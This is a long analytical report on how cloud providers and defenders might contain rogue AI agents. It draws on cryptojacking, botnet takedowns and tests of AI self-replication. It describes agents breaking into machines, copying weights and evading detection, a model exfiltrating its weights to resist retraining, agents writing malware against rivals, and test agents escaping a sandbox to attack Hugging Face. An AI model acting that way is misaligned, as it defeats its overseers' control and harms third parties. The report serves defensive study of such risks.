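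The police arrested Parks in April 2024, and he pleaded guilty to wire fraud that December. In August 2025 a judge sentenced him to a year and a day in prison and ordered him to forfeit $500,000 and a Mercedes-Benz. Prosecution may deter other people, but in this case it came years too late to limit the damage. With a rogue agent, there may also be no person to prosecute.

### From mining coins to stealing AI

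Thieves can also use a stolen cloud credential for LLMjacking. Sysdig, which coined the term, has called it "the new cryptomining" and dates the first documented cases to mid-2024.

Losses from LLMjacking can be much larger than those from mining. Google Cloud's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes investigations by Google's threat researchers and Mandiant. In some cases, fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day, and at some organisations they reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026). Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports that the victims included banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies on three continents.

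At $100,000 a day, a victim could lose $33,000 to $50,000 between updates of AWS's spending alerts. Losses would still take ten days to reach $1 million, so some of the victims presumably went a long time without noticing the attack or without finding the right credential to revoke.

Some thieves sell the access they steal. Techzine reported on a campaign in which one group scanned for exposed AI servers as part of a supply chain that also checked and sold access to them. Decoy servers recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. A rogue agent that depends on a hosted model could use such a market to buy a credential instead of stealing one.

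In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of one such business, a group it calls Storm-2139. They had collected leaked customer credentials and used them to get into AI services, including Microsoft's own. They then altered the services and resold access to people who wanted to make harmful images, including fake intimate pictures of celebrities. A court order let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. In February 2025 Microsoft named four of the alleged developers, who were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

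Microsoft said the seizure disrupted the group and set some members against each other. The shared website was a good target because many buyers depended on it and it was harder to replace than a stolen key. But a lawsuit is slow, and seizing one seller's website leaves other sellers in business.

LLMjacking is easier to stop than mining in one respect. Revoking a stolen key cuts off a thief who is calling a hosted model, because every request needs a valid credential, but it does not stop miners that are already running.

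### How far the comparison with AI agents goes

Providers can deal with individual cases quickly when software makes the decision, as when AWS quarantined leaked keys within two minutes. They are slower when a person has to judge whether a customer is honest. Either way, the activity persists because intruders can easily get another account or key.

Two cases outside mining show the same pattern. In 2021 Google stopped a group from using free cloud projects to inflate YouTube view counts, and the group quickly moved to another Google service that offered free projects. Google later disrupted a group it calls PINEAPPLE, which was abusing a service for running code. According to Security Boulevard, PINEAPPLE came back only intermittently and at lower volumes, so the disruption was useful even though it didn't stop the group completely.

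Cryptojacking is a weaker comparison for an agent that carries its own weights, because each removal sets the agent back more than it would a miner. A miner can use almost any processor and loses little when someone stops it, because it has usually already sent its results to the pool. The agent has to find another machine with suitable AI chips and copy its weights there. For the largest model in the copying tests by Air and colleagues, the transfer would take around 16 minutes over a one-gigabit connection. The agent also loses any notes and credentials it hasn't saved elsewhere.

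A light agent that calls a hosted model is much more like a miner, because it can restart almost anywhere as long as it has saved its files and can still reach a model.

Mining campaigns also have people behind them. If a provider removed all of Automated Libra's miners, the group could start again. If a rogue agent has no human helper, removing every copy could end the outbreak for good, as long as no stored copy restarts. Complete removal is therefore more valuable against such an agent than against a miner.

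Stopping a rogue agent may be more necessary than stopping cryptojacking. A provider can tolerate some mining as a cost of doing business, so reducing a mining campaign by 95% is a good result. But if an agent is capable of serious harm, the remaining 5% could still be a serious problem.

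## What does the record of botnet and worm takedowns show?

Police and technology companies have often tried to shut down a particular botnet for good. Their attempts are the best available evidence on how to stop software that has already spread to many machines. One botnet was active again about a week after its takedown. Another never returned to its author's control, although it was still on nearly a million computers six years later.

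### How a takedown works

In the simplest botnets, each hijacked machine regularly contacts a command-and-control server for instructions from the operator. Most takedowns attack that connection, because a few dozen servers are much easier to deal with than a million machines with different owners.

Police can seize the servers that control a botnet, or a court can order their hosting companies to switch them off. Defenders can also take over the domain names that infected machines use to find those servers. The company that manages the names redirects them to a machine the defenders control, called a sinkhole. Infected machines then connect to the sinkhole, which sends them no commands and records their addresses so that someone can warn the owners.

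None of this removes the malware from the infected machines. Defenders can sometimes do that remotely. In 2023 the FBI deleted Qakbot from victims' computers under a US court order, according to the Shadowserver Foundation's *Qakbot Historical Bot Infections Special Report* (2023). Otherwise the clean-up depends on owners, who may not know their machines are infected. Police can also arrest the operators so that nobody is left to rebuild the botnet.

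### Conficker: cutting off millions of machines

The Conficker worm began spreading between Windows computers in November 2008, through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed four weeks earlier. Many people hadn't installed the fix, and the worm infected more than five million machines. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, describes how an informal group of companies, researchers and domain registries cut most of those machines off from the worm's author.

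Each infected machine calculated a new list of 250 domain names every day and tried to contact them. The author needed to register only one name to send out new orders, while the defenders had to block all 250. Researchers had worked out the formula behind the lists, so the defenders knew which names to block in advance. The Chinese authorities, whose cooperation the group had worried about, quickly agreed to block the names ending in .cn. By 12 February 2009 the group had registered every name for the next ten days.

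The cost of registering names could easily have ended the effort. In late 2008 the security firm FireEye had used the same method against another botnet, Srizbi, but it could afford to keep registering names for only about two weeks, and the criminals then regained control. This time ICANN, which coordinates the internet's domain names, waived its fees, and most of the companies that sell names didn't charge either.

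Conficker's author responded within weeks with a new version, Conficker C, which generated 50,000 domain names a day across the domains of more than 100 countries. Its copies could also pass updates directly to one another. The group had less than three weeks to persuade registries around the world to help and could not order any of them to, but the vast majority agreed.

The longer list did limit the damage from each missed name. A copy of Conficker C tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, so if it chose them at random, one unblocked name would reach about 1% of the machines that day. With the earlier versions, one unblocked name could reach nearly all of them. The group missed two of the earlier versions' names in March, which helped the author upgrade nearly a million machines to version C.

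In April 2009 the worm's author used the direct connections between the upgraded machines to install a spam program and fake antivirus software. No later update is known. The publicity may have frightened the author off, so the lack of later updates can't be credited entirely to the group.

A year after Conficker first appeared, 5 to 13 million computers still had its earlier versions. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) uses the sinkhole's logs to follow the clean-up for more than five years. In the median country, infections fell by 37% a year after their peak, halving about every 18 months.

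Countries with national programmes to warn owners and help them clean their machines did no better than others at removing Conficker. Internet companies may have decided that cleaning up a disconnected botnet wasn't worth the effort. But a machine that still has Conficker is probably open to other malware. About 15% of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole for another botnet, GameOver Zeus, in late 2014 had also contacted Conficker's.

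### TrickBot and Emotet: taking the servers

TrickBot ran on more than a million computers, according to *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet* (Bajak, 2020). Criminals used it to rob bank accounts and spread ransomware, which locks victims' files until they pay. On 6 October 2020 Microsoft obtained an order from a federal court in Virginia. The order allowed Microsoft to disable the internet addresses of the botnet's command servers and make the servers' contents inaccessible, according to SiliconANGLE (2020). Security firms, network operators and a financial industry group had helped Microsoft study the botnet.

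Microsoft soon disabled 62 of Trickbot's 69 command servers, or 90%, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft and partners cut off key Trickbot botnet infrastructure* (2020). Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) put the share at 94% by 18 October, counting replacements that the criminals had tried to bring online. Microsoft must therefore have disabled a larger share of the replacements than of the original servers.

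But 94% was not enough, because a botnet may need only one working server to send its machines the addresses of new ones. Researchers saw TrickBot activity return about a week after the takedown, TechTarget reported. A few servers in Brazil, Colombia, Indonesia and Kyrgyzstan still answered, according to CyberScoop's *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*, and Microsoft went back to court for further orders. Black Lotus Labs, a research team that partnered with Microsoft, had said from the start that the operation might only raise the criminals' costs.

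Police were more thorough with Emotet, which had infected more than 1.6 million machines. In January 2021, authorities in eight countries took control of its servers, according to Eurojust's *World's most dangerous malware EMOTET disrupted through global action* (2021). Arete's *Good Europol Hunting* describes how the authorities used those servers to send infected machines an update that deactivated the malware. Police also arrested at least two of the people behind it, according to Security Boulevard. A month later, Trend Micro had seen no new Emotet activity.

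Emotet returned that November. Its operators relied on the TrickBot gang to install it on an initial set of machines, according to The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation*. The incomplete takedown of TrickBot had therefore helped to undo the thorough takedown of Emotet. The new botnet was still small, and The Record thought it would be hard for the operators to rebuild it to its former size in the following months.

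### GameOver Zeus and Sality: botnets without a centre

TrickBot, Emotet and the early versions of Conficker were fragile because their machines relied on servers or domain names that someone else could take away. A peer-to-peer botnet has no such central point. Its machines pass orders among themselves, so defenders gain very little by seizing a few of them.

GameOver Zeus, which stole bank passwords, worked this way. It had infected 500,000 to one million computers, according to the law firm Hunton. CRN's *Zeus Gameover Botnet Disrupted In Crackdown Tied To CryptoLocker* reported that investigators believed it had stolen more than $100 million. Agencies from ten countries and several private companies moved against it on 30 May 2014, after months of technical and legal preparation described in CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014).

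The defenders manipulated the lists that infected machines used to find one another. *Peer Pressure* (2026), by the security company CrowdStrike, describes how the company used the same kind of technique in August 2026 against Sality, a botnet dating from 2003. Each infected machine kept a list of others and checked every 40 minutes whether they still answered. It accepted any machine that replied correctly, without verifying its identity.

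CrowdStrike could therefore join the network, remove the genuine entries from the lists and insert its own machines. Once an infected computer's list contained only CrowdStrike's machines, the computer could no longer reach the operator. Most infected computers were behind firewalls, so CrowdStrike couldn't contact them directly and had to wait for them to connect to one of its machines.

Defenders need to isolate infected machines across the whole network at about the same time. If they paused after isolating half, the other half could pass on fresh lists and new orders. They also have to close any other route to the operator. In the Sality operation, authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania took action against domains linked to the botnet, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. This kept infected machines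 from downloading more malware while CrowdStrike was still isolating them.

Some newer botnets are designed with several command channels. Glassworm, which targets programmers, had four separate ones, according to CrowdStrike's *Disrupting Glassworm*. One of them used messages on a public blockchain, where nobody can delete them.

The GameOver Zeus operation had an immediate effect, clearly visible in Polish monitoring data that Virus Bulletin (2014) reproduced. By July, though, criminals were spreading a new version. In 2015 Asghari and colleagues called the operation more of a tug of war than a definitive takedown.

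Sality's takedown is too recent to judge. The botnet had reached up to a million machines at its peak, according to The Sofia Globe's *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet* (2026), but CrowdStrike found only about 15,000 still infected. The company still told Reuters that this was its most complex botnet takeover, The Record reported. Police had been working on the case since 2017, according to Kapko's *Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (2026).

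CrowdStrike says the operator cannot recover the botnet, and the way Sality spreads makes this claim credible. Sality attaches itself to other programs' files, so a corrected version would have to compete with the old one for the same files. This left the operator with no easy way to fix the weakness.

### Shai-Hulud: a worm that spread through stolen credentials

In September 2025 a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public registry where programmers download reusable JavaScript code in packages. When a developer installed an infected package, the worm searched the machine for credentials, posted what it found publicly on GitHub, and added itself to other packages the developer could change. Anyone who installed the new versions of those packages ran the worm too.

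Krebs on Security (2025) reported at least 187 infected npm packages on 16 September, including some from CrowdStrike. A week later, the US cybersecurity agency CISA put the number at more than 500 in *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025).

Shai-Hulud could spread without instructions from a command server, because each infection could continue with whatever credentials it found. That makes it the closest of these cases to a rogue agent, although it followed fixed rules, unlike the AI-driven worm that researchers have built in a laboratory.

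The Shai-Hulud worm was vulnerable because it depended on one registry, npm. npm could remove the infected packages without every developer's help, much as a cloud provider can stop a machine without the customer's help. npm also tightened its publishing rules, including requiring a second proof of identity from developers publishing from their own machines, according to TAG Security's *Shai-Hulud Self-Replicating Worm*. But deleting a package did not revoke the credentials that the worm had already published. A second version of the worm spread in November 2025.

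### How long recovery took

| Takedown | Size | Main method | Time to recovery | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker, February 2009 | Over 5 million machines | Registering and blocking domain names | No full recovery; partial upgrade within weeks | Millions of machines still infected a year later, but mostly cut off |
| GameOver Zeus, May 2014 | 500,000 to 1 million machines | Manipulating peer lists | About six weeks, for a new version | Still a "tug of war" in 2015 |
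| TrickBot, October 2020 | Over 1 million machines | Court orders against servers | About a week | Helping to rebuild Emotet a year later |
| Emotet, January 2021 | Over 1.6 million machines | Seizing servers, remote deactivation, arrests | About ten months | Active again on a small scale |
| Shai-Hulud, September 2025 | Over 500 packages | Deleting packages, stricter publishing rules | About two months, for a new version | Infected more packages in the second wave |

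The recovery times are only roughly comparable, because TrickBot's runs until researchers saw activity again, while those for GameOver Zeus and Shai-Hulud run until a new version appeared. The sizes are also uncertain, because defenders usually count IP addresses. Many home connections change address often, so one infected computer can be counted several times. More than 11 million addresses had some link to Sality over the years, although it never controlled more than about a million machines at once.

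### Whether arrests keep a botnet down

Botnets recovered fairly quickly when their operators stayed free. TrickBot was active again within about a week of its takedown. Nobody had publicly identified its operators at the time, according to Neowin's *Microsoft has disabled 94% of Trickbot's critical operational infrastructure*. US prosecutors had charged GameOver Zeus's suspected administrator but had not caught him when the new version appeared.

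Emotet took ten months to return after at least two arrests. The arrests may have caused the delay, but police had also deactivated Emotet on the infected machines, so the remaining operators had to rebuild from almost nothing. There are too few cases to tell which mattered more.

Pyotr Levashov's career gives a better reason to pursue operators. He ran the peer-to-peer botnet Kelihos and, before that, Storm and Waledac, according to CrowdStrike's *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet*. Waledac was the spam program that Conficker installed in 2009. Someone who has run three botnets can probably start a fourth. Police arrested Levashov in 2017, at about the time defenders took over Kelihos.

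Conficker did not recover, even though its author was still unidentified when the Rendon Group wrote its study. In 2011 police arrested several people connected with the fake antivirus software. By then, infections were falling and the author had long ago lost control of most of the machines. The defenders succeeded mainly because they kept blocking the worm's domain names every day for years.

### The same malware, twice in five months

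On 12 November 2026 Europol, the EU's police agency, announced that police in nine countries had seized 235 servers and 257 domains (Otto, 2026, *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials*). These supported three kinds of malware that criminals could buy or rent. The action was part of Operation Endgame, a joint campaign by police and private companies that began in 2024.

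One target was Gootloader, which spread through hacked websites and had infected at least 25,000 computers since 2018. Police cleaned 681 of those websites. With a court's permission, US authorities also removed the malware remotely from more than 100 servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026). Unlike switching off the servers, this kept the websites running for their owners.

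Another target was StealC, which steals passwords. In June, police took down more than a hundred servers and domains in an operation against StealC and other malware, according to the Dutch police's *Operation Endgame*. In November, they dismantled 102 servers tied to StealC. Either its operators had found new servers or police had missed many of the old ones.

The servers seized in November also held stolen credentials belonging to 6.4 million victims. Police arranged for victims to check whether theirs were included. Until victims change those credentials, a thief or a rogue agent with another copy may still be able to use them.

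### What carries over to AI agents

Conficker kept spreading after defenders cut it off from its operators. In May 2009, the security company Symantec estimated that it was still infecting 50,000 machines a day, some for the second time. This did fairly little harm because the new copies were waiting for instructions they never received. An AI agent that makes its own decisions would not have to wait for instructions, and it might have no operator to arrest.

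Defenders would therefore have to remove the copies, which was the least successful part of the response to Conficker. A clean-up that removes 37% of the copies in a year would not stop an agent that copies itself every five hours.

An agent that calls a hosted model depends on the AI company's servers much as a botnet depends on its command server, so the company could cut the agent off by refusing its requests. Before doing so, the company could record the addresses the requests come from, as a sinkhole does, and pass them to the cloud providers hosting the copies. As with blocking Conficker's domain names, cutting the agent off would work only if every company with a suitable model took part.

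If the copies exchange information, defenders might be able to join their network, as CrowdStrike did with Sality. But Sality had communicated the same way for 20 years. Conficker's author changed tactics within weeks, and an AI agent might do so faster.

An agent that carries its own weights may have no channel to cut, but it needs far more computing power than a botnet program. Conficker went unnoticed on many computers partly because it used so little of their capacity. To match TrickBot's size, a million copies of the largest model in the copying tests by Air and colleagues would need two million H100 chips, which would cost $120 million to $190 million a day to rent.

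Such an agent would probably have to stay much smaller than a large botnet. Most of its copies would run in data centres, where staff can isolate a machine within minutes of finding a copy on it, and each copy would add to somebody's bill. Conficker, by contrast, survived mostly on the home connections of people who didn't know they had it.

Smaller models reduce this advantage, because some can run on a powerful home computer. Cleaning up those computers would again depend on their owners, as it did with Conficker, but the copies of the model would not need outside commands to act.

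## How well can AI agents copy themselves in tests?

AI agents can now break into a prepared machine and set up a working AI model on it without human help. In one set of tests, a model released in May 2025 succeeded in 6% of its attempts, and a successor released in February 2026 succeeded in 81%. But the machines were easy to break into, nobody tried to stop the agents, and the researchers paid for everything. The tests are therefore good evidence of what agents can do, but little evidence of how long a copy would last in a real cloud.

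### Early tests of separate skills

RepliBench, which Black and colleagues published in 2025, divided replication into tasks for obtaining resources, getting a model's weights, installing the model on a new machine, and keeping it running. According to Air and colleagues, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. Ten attempts is a generous allowance, because a model that fails 93% of the time will still succeed at least once in ten attempts about half the time.

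RepliBench tested some of the skills an agent needs to rent a machine, and agents were weak at passing identity checks. But it scored each skill separately, so no agent had to do the whole job. An agent that completes each of five steps 80% of the time will complete all five only about 33% of the time.

Other researchers soon combined some of the steps. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Pan and colleagues in which the open-weight model Qwen2.5-32B copied itself to another machine in 70% of attempts. Pan's team had given it access to that machine, so it didn't have to break in.

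### Breaking in and copying a model

Air and colleagues, from the AI safety group Palisade Research, tested the full sequence of steps in May 2026. An agent on one machine had to break into a second, find login details there, copy across a model and the software to run it, and get the new copy to answer a query. The agent received one prompt at the start and then worked alone.

The commercial models copied Qwen's weights, not their own. The results for three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus show where the improvement came from. These results exclude runs in which the model refused the task.

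| Model | Released | Took full control of the target | Copied the weights | Got the copy working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 100% | 22% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 100% | 86% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 97% | 97% | 81% |

All three models broke in almost every time. The newer ones were better at moving the weights and getting the software to run. Each model had only 36 or 37 scored runs, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the increase is much too large to be due to chance. AI companies would find it hard to train this skill out of a model, because customers want agents that can set up software on a server.

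OpenAI's models improved too, from 0% for GPT-5 to 33% for GPT-5.4. The 33% excludes the 46 of 82 runs in which GPT-5.4 refused the task, so its success rate over all runs was about 15%. Refusals are a weak defence, though, as Air and colleagues found that the same model might refuse the task under one description and accept it under another.

Among the open-weight models, which copied their own weights, Qwen3.6-27B had the highest success rate, at 33%. The much larger Qwen3.5-122B-A10B reached 19%. A provider therefore can't assume that the agents best at copying themselves will need the most expensive machines.

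Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. Starting from one prompt, Qwen3.6-27B spread through three more machines in 2 hours 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per copy. The researchers then ended the test, although the last copy was still able to continue.

Such chains are less reliable than that run suggests. In separate tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third, each against a different target. An agent with only one attempt at each step would complete all three about 0.1% of the time, though a real agent could keep trying.

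If each attempt takes 54 minutes and a third of them succeed, an agent makes a new copy about every 2.7 hours. By this rough estimate, a provider would have to remove each copy within that time, on average, to shrink the population. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate by the security company Mandiant that the median organisation takes ten days to detect an intruder.

Outside the laboratory, an agent would probably make copies much more slowly. In most of the tests, the prompt named the target, which had one simple planted weakness, no defensive software, and login details stored where an intruder could find them. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck would be finding real servers that have both suitable AI chips and a weakness the agent can exploit. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, the security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly compared such test environments to "soft jelly"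 and expected less alarming results in a company with even moderate monitoring.

In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. This makes detection harder, because a provider watching for large transfers between infected machines would see only a customer downloading a popular model.

### A worm that adapts to each machine

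A traditional worm carries a fixed set of ways to get into other machines, so customers can stop it by fixing those weaknesses. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) built a prototype worm that works out how to attack each machine it encounters. They released it 15 times in an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each run started from a single infected machine and lasted seven days.

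On average, the worm took full control of 23.1 machines and started copies of itself on 20.4. Only 44% of its attempts to take control succeeded, mostly because the model wrote faulty code. It spread anyway because new copies kept retrying the machines that earlier copies had failed to enter.

The researchers made the last step easier by giving the worm special tools for installing itself. The model had often made mistakes when setting up the software without them. With the tools, the worm started a copy on 88% of the machines it had taken over.

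The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one Nvidia A100, an older AI chip. Infected machines without such a chip sent their requests to infected machines that had one. Most copies were therefore light agents that called a hijacked machine instead of an AI company, so no AI company could refuse their requests.

The worm can survive the loss of any one machine because requests move to another, so Guan and colleagues say it has no single point of failure. But only five of the 33 machines counted as having AI chips. If a defender isolated all five, the remaining copies would have no model to call unless the worm controlled another AI chip elsewhere. A cloud provider knows which of its machines have AI chips, so it could isolate those first.

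In the main runs, the model ran on a shared pool of the researchers' own chips because they had too few to equip every test network. These runs may make the worm look faster than it would be if it relied entirely on captured chips. The researchers tested the skipped step separately, and the worm set up both the model and a new copy of itself in 22 of 32 attempts.

Even so, it spread slowly. Guan and colleagues say in a Q&A about the work that it took about five days to reach half the network, because each target required hundreds of requests to the model. That is roughly one new machine every seven hours. A defender who cleaned machines at that rate could have roughly kept pace, but only by also fixing the weakness on each one, since surviving copies could otherwise get back in.

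Customers may have little time to make those fixes. Three extra machines had weaknesses that became public only after the model's training data ended. The worm could look up published information about those weaknesses, and it took full control in 41 of 67 attempts.

The network was also unusually exposed. Every machine had at least one planted weakness, none had antivirus or other active defences, and the worm did not try to hide. Guan and colleagues call the network's layout a worst case because nothing separated one group of machines from another. The closest cloud equivalent would be a single badly organised customer account.

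The worm sometimes changed its own code after a failed attempt, so Guan and colleagues enforced containment from the hypervisor, where the worm could not reach it. Cloud providers also control the hypervisor, which is a good reason to put their emergency controls there rather than in software on the customer's machine.

### Small models on household devices

In October 2026 Anthropic warned that AI might soon spread without data centres. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimated that small models could be months away from copying themselves across cheap internet-connected devices, such as smart ovens and off-brand TV boxes, which a cloud provider could not switch off.

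In a hardware test, researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 Android TV boxes, each of which cost about $55 and had too little memory to hold the model alone. *A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) reports that the boxes together produced 0.39 tokens, or fragments of text, per second. At that speed, a 500-token reply takes about 21 minutes, and an agent may need hundreds of replies to get into one new machine.

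In a separate test of spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud machines to behave like Android devices and put an agent on one of them, with instructions to copy itself to the others. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*). Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them.

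So no single model has done what the warning describes. GLM-5.2 could spread but is larger than the models meant for such devices, and the models that might fit on them could not complete the process. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think small self-copying agents may be possible soon afterwards.

Small models were already good at some of the steps. One with 9 billion parameters got a model running on eight of the nine types of hardware tested. Nolan also reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. If agents learn from each other this way, wiping one copy's disk also erases what earlier copies learned, unless the notes are stored elsewhere.

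Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread, and that the target machines required no login. Saxton notes that Anthropic's researchers had themselves called the results an upper bound because the machines required no login, and had acknowledged that they did not yet have a complete rogue replicator.

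Kurtzer's criticism of the test is fair, though real household devices are often badly secured too. A better reason for doubt is that a single cheap device can run only a small AI model. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters on a small home computer with 4 GB of memory and gave the model a list of three devices it could control. The model reported switching on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

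Zhou and Freeman expect such an outbreak to be slow, taking days to double in size. But if it doubled every three days and nobody removed any copies, one copy would become a million in about two months. Home users cleaned up Conficker far too slowly to stop growth at that rate, so device makers and internet companies would probably have to do most of the cleanup.

### Copying under threat, and without instructions

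The agents in these three experiments were instructed to spread, and nothing was removing their copies. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes a test that changes the second condition by requiring the agent to replicate under "persistent termination threats".

This is closer to what an agent would face from a cloud provider, but success in such a test depends heavily on how fast the copies disappear. A provider could also revoke the agent's credentials or suspend its account, which is much harsher than ending one program at a time.

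In 2025, four of the same researchers had studied whether models would copy themselves under pressure. They gave models access to a cluster, a group of machines that one system manages, and more than half of the models tried to replicate, according to Air and colleagues. Because the models already had this access, the study tested their willingness to replicate more than their ability.

Evidence of AI agents copying themselves unprompted is still limited. Air and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, although success on tasks that measure the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. They also cite a 2024 experiment in which Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developers would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights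 in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training.

ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* describes a 2026 test in which researchers told several agents to rewrite the same program in different programming languages on one virtual machine, without telling them about each other. Within four hours, the agents had written self-replicating malware to attack their rivals, though they were not copying their own models.

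METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside four leading AI companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, meaning groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that the agents could not have made these deployments highly robust against security and monitoring.

### The routes that nobody tested from start to finish

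The Palisade, Toronto and Anthropic experiments all tested whether agents could break into existing machines. None of the agents had to open a cloud account or use a stolen credential to order new machines from a provider, so identity checks, quotas and records of new machines could not have stopped them.

Testing those routes might also make the agents look more capable. With a stolen cloud credential, an agent can order a machine with suitable chips and skip the break-in, which is the step most likely to fail against a well-defended target. It would still have to copy the model and get it running. Claude Opus 4.6 did this in 29 of the 35 runs in which it took control of the target.

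The agents also didn't have to pay for anything. Qwen3.6-27B needs a chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, so the four machines in its chain would have cost about $100 to $190 a day. An agent renting them would need that much income just to keep them running.

No provider tried to suspend anyone's account. One of the three companies in the Palisade chain hosted two of the four machines, so it could have removed half the copies. But it would have had to act before the last copy started, because each copy could continue without the one that created it. A useful next test would let an agent rent machines under ordinary quotas while a provider's security team tried to find and remove it.

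### Experts' estimates of the damage

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), from the research organisation GovAI, surveyed experts on how much damage worms might do if AI made them easier to build. It covered worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. These would be weapons that people build with AI's help, and they would not need to carry a model, so the estimates don't directly measure the risk from a rogue agent.

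Each round of the survey between July 2025 and January 2026 had only 17 to 21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and people with strong forecasting records. Respondents compared a world in which AI stopped improving with one in which AI let a quarter of moderately skilled hackers develop "elite exploits" within three months. These exploits are attacks on widely used software that give an intruder extensive control of a machine without any action by its user.

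In the second world, the median estimate of the chance that a worm would cause at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti's own model gave a smaller increase, of between about $1 billion and $10 billion a year, but it counted only the first major attack.

For comparison, they estimate that the 2017 WannaCry worm caused about $1 billion of damage and NotPetya, later that year, about $10 billion. They think worse versions of either could have caused $100 billion.

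The median estimates of the risk from experts and forecasters were broadly similar, but individual respondents disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release such worms and how capable mid-level attackers are. Halstead and Righetti advise readers to treat the figures as order-of-magnitude estimates.

The survey's timing is another weakness. The median expert expected AI to reach the "elite exploit" level in 2031, and the median forecaster in 2029. Both estimates predate Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was much better than earlier models at developing such attacks, and Halstead and Righetti now consider the dates conservative.

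## What happened when real AI agents got loose in 2026?

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Hugging Face got them out of its systems after about two and a half days. OpenAI was running the agents on its own computers and could have stopped them at any time, but it didn't start doing so until six days later.

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. They escaped the closed test environment by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal service that supplied software packages. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release carried out most of the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

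### The timeline

These dates come mainly from OpenAI's technical report and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date (UTC) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's internal network | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the package service | OpenAI took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
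| 7 July | OpenAI resumed its hacking tests with a rebuilt service | |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again | None until 19 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack by unidentified AI agents | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the test |
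| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had taken | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible |
| 23–29 July | | OpenAI shut down the research model and its relatives |

The accounts differ on some details, but not in ways that change the order of the main events. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) summarises an OpenAI conference talk that dated the company's first contact with Hugging Face to 16 July, a day earlier than OpenAI's report does. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, Hugging Face found that agents had full control of an outside machine by 04:01 on 9 July, but OpenAI's first confirmed record of such control is from 11:34.

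### The alert in June and the shutdown on 5 July

After the alert on 27 June, responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym and found that agents were also using the package service to leave each other messages and to reach other parts of the network. The staff saw no need to stop them, possibly because agents taking a hacking test can be expected to scan networks. Stopping the test then would have ended the activity two weeks before the intrusion.

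The agents used the package service so heavily that it crashed late on 4 July. Responders investigating the crash discovered the break-in. OpenAI had a rebuilt service running by 01:16 on 6 July, with the known weaknesses blocked, and three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed that day. But an agent got through at 00:06 on 8 July.

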